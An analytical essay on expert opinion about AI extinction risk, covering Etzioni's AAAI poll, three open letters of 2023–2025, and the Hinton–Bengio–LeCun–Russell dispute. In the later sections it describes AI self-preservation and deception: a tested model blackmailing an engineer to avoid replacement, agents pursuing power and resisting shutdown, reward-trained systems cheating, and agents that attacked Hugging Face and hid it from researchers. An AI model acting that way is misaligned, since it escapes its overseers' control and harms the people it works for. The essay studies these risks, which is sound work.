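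People who thought the subject misguided may have chosen not to respond. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom had avoided loaded terms such as "singularity" in their definition, but their invitation to the most cited authors named Bostrom's forthcoming book, which had "Dangers" in its subtitle. To check for non-response bias, they pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that people who hadn't replied expected machine intelligence later than those who had. Three answers can't show much, and the check covered only dates, not how worried people were.

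### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, doubted, with some grounds, that Bostrom's surveys represented the field. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, and that the largest group specialised in general intelligence and might be predisposed to expect it early. Walsh asked 200 authors from two leading AI conferences the same question about dates in 2017, and their median year for a 50% chance was 2061.

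In March 2016, AAAI sent an anonymous poll on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for sustained contributions to AI. Eighty replied, or 41%. According to Walsh, they included Hinton, Norvig and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. As AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records, the poll had one question. After quoting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, it asked: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" The answers were:

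- in the next 10 years: 0%
- in the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5% (6 people)
- in more than 25 years: 67.5% (54 people)
- never: 25% (20 people)

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". By 2019 the article had a softer title, to the effect that most experts considered AI less of a threat than readers might think.

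He counted 74 of the 80 fellows, or 92.5%, as not expecting superintelligence within 25 years, because 54 expected it later and 20 never expected it. He treated anything further off as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that the experts do not see superintelligence as a threat.

The arithmetic is right, but Etzioni added the step about the horizon himself, and nobody had asked the fellows whether they accepted it. Russell, who had ticked "more than 25 years", objected in the same magazine with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the poll contained no question about a threat to humanity. They wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Bostrom had stated in his book that his argument did not depend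 on a breakthrough being close, and he thought the experts in his surveys gave too little weight to late dates.

As evidence about fear of superintelligence, the poll shows at most that the 20 fellows who answered "never" had no reason for it. The other 60 might all have considered it a grave danger, or none of them might have, so the share of fellows worried about superintelligence could be anywhere from 0% to 75%. Even those who answered "never" might have feared misuse or the loss of control over weaker systems.

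Etzioni's results also did not contradict the earlier survey. The most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's sample had given a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of machines that could do most human jobs, and superintelligence would come later. Someone with those expectations in 2016 would have ticked "more than 25 years". Walsh also thought the two sets of answers looked similar on one reading, but warned that Etzioni's ambiguous question and broad categories made them hard to compare.

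Dafoe and Russell had direct evidence about risk, but not much. More than half of the most cited authors who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or higher, so it is unlikely that a few extreme answers produced the group's 21% average. But only 29 of the 100 authors in this group replied, and more than half of 29 could be as few as 15 people. Their answers are enough to refute the claim that no leading researcher was worried, but not to establish that most were.

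In his printed reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed with Dafoe and Russell that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He maintained that scientists should judge statements about AI risk by data, some of which his poll had supplied. He did not respond to the objection that the poll had never asked about risk. That year, AI Impacts asked about risk in the first of its much larger surveys of AI researchers.

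## Three open letters of 2023 and 2025: who signed, and what they signed

The open letter that the Future of Life Institute organised in 2015 asked for more research. In March 2023, when companies were selling powerful chatbots to the public, the institute called on AI companies to pause their most advanced work. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement about extinction. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

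People often cite the three together as proof that experts fear extinction. But the texts describe the danger differently and ask for different things.

| | Pause letter (March 2023) | Extinction statement (May 2023) | Superintelligence statement (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger named | "profound risks to society and humanity" | "risk of extinction from AI" | None in the statement itself; its preface lists several, including extinction |
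| Request | Stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months | Make reducing the risk a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold |
| Probability of disaster | None | None | None |
| Specific policy | Yes | No | Yes, in outline |

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) begins by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. The signers accuse AI companies of an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that nobody can reliably control. They ask whether machines should flood the world with propaganda, and whether people should automate all jobs, even fulfilling ones, develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or risk losing control of civilisation.

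The last two questions are the most alarming part of the letter, and signers commit to less by endorsing a question than by endorsing an assertion. The letter does not use the word "extinction", although a few of the works it cites have "existential risk" in their titles.

The request is more definite. The signers asked all AI companies to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. If the companies could not quickly agree to do so, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The companies and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules, with outside experts checking that companies follow them. The signers did not ask anyone to withdraw existing products or to stop AI research in general. Critics complained that "more powerful than GPT-4" was unclear. The organisers' *FAQs about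 FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) suggested measuring power by the total computation used to train a system.

### False signatures

The institute had sent the letter out under embargo, but somebody shared it early on social media, and pranksters added other people's names. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Bill Gates appeared near the top of the list, and later so did the rapper Ja Rule. Altman's name was the most surprising, because he would have been asking his own company to stop. When Brandon Gorrell of the online publication Pirate Wires asked, Anthony Aguirre of the institute replied that the signatures of Altman and Gates "were fake" and that the institute had tightened its checks. Altman's name then appeared on the letter again.

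Yann LeCun, by then chief AI scientist at Meta, also had to deny signing. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* quotes him as writing, "I disagree with its premise." His signature was somewhat plausible because he had signed the milder 2015 letter.

The institute stopped displaying new names while it caught up with its checks. It said it had directly verified the signatures near the top of the list, but that excluded the great majority of signers. Some of the famous names have separate confirmation. A Reuters reporter established that Elon Musk had signed, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* confirms that Bengio, Mila's founder, signed too.

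The false names embarrassed the organisers, but prominent AI researchers did sign the letter, so the false names are a poor reason to dismiss it. Because of them, though, any particular person's signature is worth checking against a second source before reporting it.

### The protest by researchers whose work the letter cited

The letter cited 12 works to support its opening claim about profound risks. One was a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Its four listed authors objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They welcomed some of the letter's recommendations, such as labelling synthetic media, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They thought talk of powerful digital minds made people trust chatbots too much and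 drew blame away from the companies that built them. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

They listed three kinds of harm that AI was already causing: exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The letter asks about machine-made propaganda, objects to leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders", and recommends making someone liable for harm caused by AI, so their complaint that it addressed none of these harms is too strong. But it never mentions the workers or the data.

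Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut also objected to the letter's use of her work. She had co-written a paper arguing that present-day AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war by influencing people's decisions. She told Reuters that AI doesn't need human-level intelligence to do that (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). She believed that AI could contribute to a catastrophe, but disagreed with the letter about which AI could do so and how.

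Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that citing researchers means claiming that they endorse the sentence that cites them, not the whole letter. Even by that standard, "Stochastic Parrots" was a poor citation, because the sentence is about systems with human-competitive intelligence and the paper rejects that description of language models. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, was also cited and stood by the letter.

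### Why the early signers signed

The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit organisations. The other signers had no part in the drafting. By Goldman's reasoning about experts who agree, how much weight their names add therefore depends on how critically they read the letter.

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked signers of the letter calling for a six-month pause why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, mainly the first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly all the early signers from MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signers. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" in parts of the letter.

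Some signers disagreed with most of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signer had not read the whole text. They signed to get the attention of AI developers, regulators or the public. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market.

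Many of the signers' worries were about harms that Gebru and colleagues had also raised, including misinformation, concentrated power and the treatment of content moderators. The protesters were therefore objecting to a text whose signers often agreed with them about what was most urgent.

A minority had more serious fears. James Koppel, who had done research on programming tools at MIT, argued that people should not pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics and AI lab in South Africa, worried that criminals might use AI to produce poisons that could kill large numbers of people. Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, repeated Wiener's warning about badly chosen goals.

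The study is coursework and states that its sample is small and biased. It also gives no number for its "large majority", so it cannot show what proportion of all the signers feared extinction. It does show that some people signed without fearing it, so a signature alone does not prove that the signer did.

### The one-sentence statement on extinction

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023, is a single sentence. Its signers hold that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, along with other threats to whole societies, such as nuclear war and pandemics. The statement's brevity made it much harder to sign without noticing what it claimed. According to the preface, people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted to show how many experts took those risks seriously.

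The Center for AI Safety confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that there were initially more than 350 signatures.

Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included Russell, his textbook co-author Peter Norvig, Barto, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who 14 years earlier had co-chaired the AAAI panel that was sceptical about loss of control. Gates, whom an earlier list had included without his consent, agreed to be listed on this one.

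The center labels each signer as either an AI scientist or another notable figure. It labels 29 of the first 50 names as AI scientists and 21 as other notable figures. The second group includes a congressman, a climate scientist and a professor of constitutional law, but also the chief technology officers of OpenAI and Microsoft. These 50 are among the most prominent signers, so the proportions may differ in the rest of the list.

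No leader of Meta had signed when the center issued its press release. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) also noted that LeCun had not signed, unlike Hinton and Bengio, with whom he shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. A missing name is harder to interpret than a signature, because the person may have refused, overlooked the request or never been asked. Andrew Ng made his position clear the following week in a newsletter, *Existential Risk?*, where he wrote that he greatly respected some of the signers but didn't "get" their fear.

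### What a signature on the statement means

Anyone who signed the statement in good faith accepted that AI poses some risk of extinction and that reducing it deserves high priority. Signers did not have to accept any particular probability, date, account of how extinction would happen, or policy.

A researcher who puts the risk at 50% could sign, and so could one who puts it at 1%. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of everyone dying means 80 million expected deaths, enough to justify making the risk a priority. The first researcher might want to shut down AI development, while the second might want only more money for safety research.

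This also explains how the heads of AI companies could sign and keep building AI. Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The 22-word statement he signed was hardly more nuanced, as Fortune (2023) remarked, but it contained no specific demands on his company. His signature is good evidence of what he was willing to say in public, but weaker evidence of what he would give up to reduce the risk. Critics raised a similar question about self-interest when AI company staff issued warnings in 2026.

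Some accounts of the statement add to it, starting with the center's own press release, which was headed "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The signers had agreed that both risks should be priorities, but had not compared their size.

A later article that tried to take the subject seriously also misdescribed the statement. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, dates it to 2024 and describes the signers as hundreds of AI researchers, which leaves out the politicians, executives and scholars from other fields. Neither mistake affects his argument, but readers who know the real date could conclude that there was a second statement a year later.

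### Is the statement too vague?

Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, complained that the statement would alarm people without telling them what to be alarmed about. He favoured reducing any risk, but his *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?* asked for a more specific statement that explained how extinction could happen.

The vagueness helped the organisers, since each added detail would have given someone a reason not to sign. It also limits what the statement can prove, because hundreds of people may agree that a danger exists while holding different, even incompatible, views of what it is.

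Vermeer and two colleagues later tried to answer Cristianini's question. They began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and looked at three ways a hostile AI might attack.

- **Nuclear war.** Even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive, because humanity is too numerous and too widely spread.
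- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone, but AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
- **Climate.** Ordinary global warming would not be enough. A few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases would be, if AI could get them made without anyone stopping it.

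Vermeer's team concluded that AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the necessary weapons or factories, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without people to maintain it. Vermeer considers this immensely difficult but "not absurd". His team studied whether AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, so their work supplies the missing mechanism but doesn't estimate a probability. The signers may have had other mechanisms in mind.

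### Does it distract from present harms?

The fullest case against the statement came from four AI researchers, Richards, Agüera y Arcas, Lajoie and Sridhar, who had called extinction a Hollywood plotline. Three of them belonged to Mila, Bengio's institute, and the fourth was a vice president at Google. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* granted that a superintelligent AI could conceivably kill everyone, that some research on the possibility was worthwhile, and that most of those raising the alarm were sincere. It rejected only the signers' claim that the risk should be a global priority.

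They argued that one species usually wipes out another by competing with it for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. AI currently does none of these to people. It depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent machine would have a reason to keep them alive. That would change only if machines took over everything from mining to building power stations. Such a change would be slow and visible, and people would have many chances to intervene.

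They also argued that governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many problems, so work on preventing extinction takes time away from surveillance, disinformation, lost jobs and military misuse. Sometimes the remedies conflict. Restricting the release of AI models might help keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also make companies less transparent and protect monopolies. In their view, work on present harms does not hinder work on preventing extinction in the same way.

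Finally, they compared the case for priority with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. The comparison is a good answer to someone who would reorganise society over a one-in-a-billion chance, but not to someone who puts the chance at 10%, which is high enough to justify concern without an infinite penalty. The two sides would then be disagreeing about the probability, which the statement does not give.

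Both groups of organisers had already replied that people can work on both present and future harms. In its answers to questions about the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute called them "not mutually exclusive challenges" and pointed to its support for laws on present harms. The Center for AI Safety wrote that it was crucial to deal with the harms people were already experiencing. Hendrycks added that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and that it was not too early to set up safeguards against AI.

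Hendrycks has a point against waiting for visible signs of danger, since governments may need years to prepare a response. But saying that people can care about two things at once does not fully answer an argument about limited time and money. Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from other harms is a question of fact, and neither side offered measurements in these exchanges.

The objection also doesn't support the claim that experts never gave the warning, because it presupposes that they did and that people listened.

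### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The third text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

The institute's pages give the wrong dates for the statement. One lists it under 22 September 2025. The press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), is dated 27 March 2026, although it says the launch is "today". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October 2025.

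The 2025 statement mentions extinction only in its preface, at the end of a list of concerns that also includes economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties. Someone who expects superintelligence to cause nothing worse than mass unemployment could therefore support the proposed policy and sign. Signers of the 2023 statement all endorsed a warning about a specific danger, but that statement proposed no policy.

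The policy is open to interpretation. The preface describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release says "most", which would cover much less capable machines. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how the public would approve. Its supporters also describe it differently. In the press release, Tegmark says that experts want to "ban" superintelligence, but Russell calls the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and regards it as a demand for adequate safety measures.

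A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the statement gave no details of how a moratorium would work and that enforcing one would be difficult. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a show of agreement can motivate people to work out the details.

*Say No To Reckless AI*, a 2026 declaration from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, keeps the second condition unchanged but slightly alters the first. The first condition now requires consensus that superintelligence "can" be built safely, where the 2025 statement has "will". The newer condition is easier to meet, because scientists might agree that a careful developer could build superintelligence safely and still doubt that the actual developers would.

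The signers are the most varied of the three groups. They include Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as well as the political strategist Steve Bannon, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry and the actor Stephen Fry. The organisers also advertised five Nobel laureates, of whom only Hinton is an AI researcher. The five include Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign against nuclear weapons that won the 2017 Peace Prize, though the prize went to the organisation rather than to her. The physicist Frank Wilczek, also a laureate, co-wrote the 2014 newspaper warning.

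The range of signatories shows that concern about superintelligence crosses party lines, which matters politically. It adds little evidence about what AI experts think, because neither Fry nor Bannon has special knowledge of whether people could control a superintelligent machine.

### Counting signatures without a denominator

The number of signatures is uncertain even for a single letter. On 31 March 2023, Reuters reported more than 1,800 signatures on the pause letter, while the institute claimed over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors. The pause in displaying new names may explain the difference. About two months later, Struckman and Kupiec put the total at over 50,000, but the letter's page in 2026 shows 31,810. The higher figure may have included names that the institute had not checked.

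The Future of Life Institute reported that the superintelligence statement drew more than 15,000 signatures on its first day. In 2026 the statement's website showed 71,390, including 5,000 collected by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's main site showed 134,015. Unless the institute explains the gap, "more than 70,000" is the safest figure to use.

The institute does not break down the signers by profession, so these totals do not show what share are AI scientists. The share is probably tiny, since anyone may sign, but a low share would not count against the statement. More signatures from the public would lower it even if no scientist changed their mind.

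It would be useful to know what share of AI scientists agree with an open letter, but the list of signatories doesn't show how many people were asked. Suppose 400 of 40,000 AI researchers sign a letter. If the organisers asked only 500, then 80% of those asked agreed. If they asked all 40,000, only 1% signed, and the rest may have disagreed, been too busy or disliked the wording. The list of names would look the same in both cases. Organisers could help by publishing how many experts they approached and how many refused.

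The three lists cannot be added together, because Bengio and Russell signed all three letters and many others may have signed more than one. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety said the breadth of the 2025 list demonstrated that opinions were changing, but a longer list may only mean that the organisers reached more people who already agreed.

Critics of these warnings have also signed an open letter. BCS, the British professional body for IT, published it in July 2023, and its chief executive said the signers believed that AI "won't grow up like The Terminator". He told Fortune (2023) that the letter showed what "the tech community" believed, but like the other letters, it can show only what its signers believed.

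The May 2023 statement refutes the claim that no serious AI researcher has warned of extinction, because it names that danger and its organisers checked the signatures. The pause letter is weaker evidence because many of its signers had other fears, and so is the superintelligence statement, because people could sign it for reasons other than extinction risk. None of the three letters can establish whether most AI researchers are worried, since that takes a survey that also reaches the people who would never sign.

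## Hinton, Bengio and LeCun: when the most honoured scientists disagree

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Yann LeCun did not. The three had shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, so the field's most honoured scientists are on both sides of the question. Hinton also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, which CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* attributes to his pioneering work on neural networks. These prizes show that the winners know how to make machines learn, but not whether they can foresee what the machines will do to the world, so the reasons they give matter more than their awards.

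### Hinton's change of mind

In 2023 Hinton described himself to The New Yorker as "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks". He had only recently concluded that digital intelligences might already be as good as people. He was particularly struck by how they share knowledge. A developer can run many copies of one neural network, let each learn from different data, and then merge the changes to their internal connections. Every copy then has what all the others learned, whereas people have to pass on their knowledge in sentences.

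Hinton left Google that May so he could "blow the whistle", as he put it in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. The New Yorker noted that he no longer had a financial stake in AI's success. That is a reason to think he is sincere, though he could still be wrong.

Hinton's central argument is about subgoals. In a July 2025 interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he explained that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, must be able to set intermediate goals. Someone travelling from Switzerland to North America, for example, must first get to an airport. Hinton named two subgoals that help with almost any task, gaining more power and not being switched off. An agent could therefore resist its owners even if nobody had given it the goal of surviving.

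As evidence, he cited a language model that tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to turn it off. The engineer was fictional, part of a test in which the AI company Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. The test shows that a model can resort to blackmail, but not how often one would in ordinary use.

By September 2026 Hinton was distinguishing what an AI understands from what it cares about. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports Hinton's example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI might decide to get rid of people, while a "really smart" one would realise that whoever gave the order wanted a better world for people to live in. Hinton worries that present systems care mainly about achieving the goal they have been given, and that even a benevolent superintelligence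 might take control from people "because that's the way to get stuff done".

He expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine and does not want to halt it. He wants independent evaluators to test models, and compares regulation to a car's steering wheel, not its brakes.

That same month, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said of Hinton that "all of his predictions have been wrong", according to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, adds that Huang called predictions of AI doom "hurtful". Hinton did predict in 2016 that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and he now admits that he was wrong "by about a factor of three". But "all" is far too strong, because he bet his career on neural networks when most AI researchers thought they were a dead end. Hinton's record, like Good's, is a reason to doubt the dates he gives.

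### Bengio's argument about agents

David Krueger remembers Bengio once blaming such worries on too much science fiction. According to GZERO Media, Bengio now believes that unrestrained AI could threaten humanity's existence, and asks why people wouldn't proceed with tremendous caution even if the chance were small. Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, reports that he feels guilty about helping to invent deep learning, because people can misuse it.

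Bengio and several colleagues set out his main argument in a February 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. An AI system can do great harm by itself only if it has both the ability and a goal that leads it to do so. Companies are quickly making systems more capable. They also train systems to imitate people, who want to survive, and then reward the systems for success, which can teach them to cheat whenever cheating earns more reward. Bengio concludes that developers may unintentionally build machines with dangerous goals, and may not notice until the machines are too capable to stop.

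He proposes building an AI with no goals in the world, which he calls "Scientist AI". One part would generate explanations for what it observes, and another would weigh those explanations to answer questions and attach a level of confidence to each answer. The system could also supervise agents by estimating, before an agent acted, the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and blocking the action if that probability was too high. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report.

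The plan has weaknesses. Customers pay for systems that carry out tasks, so companies have a strong reason to keep building agents. A machine that only answers questions is also easy to turn into an agent. A short program could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve some aim, and carry out each answer. Bengio's argument is therefore more convincing as an account of the danger than as a reason to expect that people will avoid it.

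### LeCun's reasons for confidence

LeCun has given two main reasons for not fearing a takeover. The first is that current language models are too limited, because they learn mostly from text, cannot plan, and lack a "world model", an internal picture of how things work that would let them predict the results of their actions. The second is that machines are unlikely to turn against people, because someone would have to design the bad intentions into them. LeCun explained both reasons to the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who put them to Hinton in the July 2025 interview the next day.

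Hinton replied that AI was improving on all those fronts. Thompson then raised a paper by Apple researchers, who had found that AI models built for reasoning failed once logic puzzles became hard enough. Hinton thought people had drawn the wrong lesson from it, since a young person who gives up on a very hard problem may still be able to reason. When Thompson suggested that such systems would also fail at the hard problems they would need to solve to harm society, Hinton said that it depended on how smart they became.

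Events since then favour Hinton on this point. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As Ma reports, Hinton noted that the agents had worked out how to collaborate and had conspired to hide what they did from human researchers. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models cannot plan. The attack was still very far from taking over the world. Even if LeCun is wrong about what these systems can do today, he could be right that they will never be able to defeat humanity.

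LeCun is confident about future systems because of how he wants to build them. He has left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop AI with world models. In his design, which he calls "objective-driven AI", the machine would predict the results of different actions and choose among those that achieved the goal people had set and satisfied a list of built-in restrictions. In 2025 Hinton suggested giving AI a "maternal instinct", because a baby controlling its mother was the only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one (Fortune, 2025). LeCun responded that this was a simplified version of what he had been proposing for years, and that submission to humans and empathy should be among the restrictions.

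LeCun and Hinton agree that future machines will need built-in concern for people, but disagree about whether engineers will manage this in time. Wiener's problem applies to LeCun's design because somebody has to write the restrictions, and a badly written restriction can fail just as a badly chosen goal can. LeCun often compares AI to jet engines, which engineers made very reliable through gradual improvement. That approach works when engineers survive the failures and learn from them, which Hinton denies would happen here. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," he said in the interview that Constantin describes.

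Ignorance of each other's arguments cannot explain the dispute. LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton, who still called him a friend in a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post. Both sides also have financial interests in the dispute. LeCun's company is developing an alternative to language models, so he gains if investors believe language models are a dead end. Bengio's organisation depends on donors who worry about AI.

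### Russell's answer to LeCun

Stuart Russell thinks the standard way of building AI is at fault because it gives a machine a fixed objective to pursue as well as possible. In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that people want to dominate one another because of how they evolved, and that a machine could be intelligent without any such drive. In an online exchange with LeCun that followed, Russell described a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. If someone might switch it off on the way, and it can prevent this by disabling that person, its best plan includes doing so, even if it has no hatred or survival instinct. LeCun replied that builders would simply add safeguards to the robot's objective.

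Russell prefers a machine that doesn't know exactly what people want and tries to find out. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which he wrote with three colleagues, explains why such a machine might let people turn it off. Let u be the value to people of some action, which the machine doesn't know. If it acts at once, it expects to achieve the average value of u, written E[u]. If it switches itself off, it achieves 0. If it lets a person decide, and that person permits the action only when u is positive, it can expect E[max(u, 0)]. This is never worse than the other options:

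E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

Suppose the action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. Letting the person decide is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the person will block the harmful case. A machine that is certain about u gains nothing by asking.

The result depends on the person judging correctly. If people often stop useful actions by mistake, the machine may achieve more by ignoring them. Nobody has shown how to make a large language model meet the proof's conditions. But the argument rebuts the objection that a machine would need evil intentions to resist its owners.

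### Mitchell, Narayanan and Kapoor

In a 2019 *New York Times* article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who later sided with LeCun in a 2023 public debate against Bengio and Max Tegmark, objected to Russell's reasoning. She found it incoherent to imagine a machine that could outwit humanity but lacked the common sense to see what people meant by their instructions. Hinton's carbon dioxide example is largely consistent with her point, since his "really smart" AI does understand. The reply to Mitchell is that understanding a wish doesn't require sharing it, just as a fraudster often knows exactly what his victims want. Her objection is stronger against stories about machines that misread orders than against Bengio's fear that training will give them goals of their own.

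In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. They expect people and institutions to limit the speed of AI's effects in the same way, however quickly laboratories improve their models. They also distinguish an AI's capability from its power. They argue that a very capable system can do little harm if nobody gives it access to money, weapons or important computers. People can limit that access through monitoring, audits and narrow permissions without first working out how to make the system's goals safe. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to make societies more resilient, which would help against many kinds of harm.

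However, an AI may take power that nobody gave it. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not hold back an agent that breaks into their computers, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that agents could get past a leading company's limits. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this was a failure of ordinary security, which better controls could have prevented. But their reassurance depends on companies keeping such controls in place, which one of the world's richest AI companies failed to do in July 2026.

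### Where Hinton's "10 to 20%" comes from

Lists of p(doom) figures often reduce these disagreements to one number per person. Hinton's is usually "10–20%", which people repeat as the chance that AI will cause human extinction, but he has given several versions of the estimate.

In March 2023 a CBS interviewer asked Hinton how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. He laughed and said the chance was between "naught percent and 100 percent", then added that it was "not inconceivable". *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* reproduces the exchange because news articles had quoted those last two words without the question or the joke.

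In a 2024 video, Hinton said he actually put the existential threat above 50%, but didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. He reached his usual estimate of 10 to 20% by taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew. The figure is therefore partly an average of his colleagues' views, and listing it beside their own estimates as if it were a separate judgement counts some of them twice.

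Hinton's most widely repeated estimate comes from an interview on BBC Radio 4 in December 2024. Macao News (2024) reported that he had raised his estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years from 10% to as much as 20%. But according to *The Guardian*, when the BBC asked whether he had changed his mind about a one-in-ten chance, he gave a less dramatic answer: "Not really, 10% to 20%." *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), which collects answers from five experts, gives the same figure for extinction within three decades.

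Nolan reports that four months after the BBC interview, Hinton told CBS there was a "10% to 20%" chance that AI systems "will take over". He called the figure a "wild guess" and gave no date. He also did not mention extinction, and a takeover could be an existential disaster without killing everyone.

In the July 2025 interview, Thompson asked whether Hinton saw a roughly one-in-five chance of "something catastrophic" happening to humanity within two decades. "More or less, yes," Hinton said. He warned that such numbers were "all just gut feelings", but confirmed that he meant a 20% chance of AI destroying everyone.

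In September 2026, the BBC programme *Newsnight* asked Hinton about an estimate that put the risk at over 10% within a decade. He said 10% seemed a reasonable guess, though nobody knew how to make a proper estimate. *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he used to think a catastrophe might be 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer. The site attributes the estimate he was asked about to Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, while Axios attributes it to Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger.

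Hinton's warning had become more serious, although his number seemed to have fallen. If the risk is 10% in each decade, the chance of getting through three decades is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. That leaves a 27% risk over 30 years, which is higher than the top of his 2024 range. He would probably object to so exact a calculation, but it shows how much a risk estimate depends on the period it covers.

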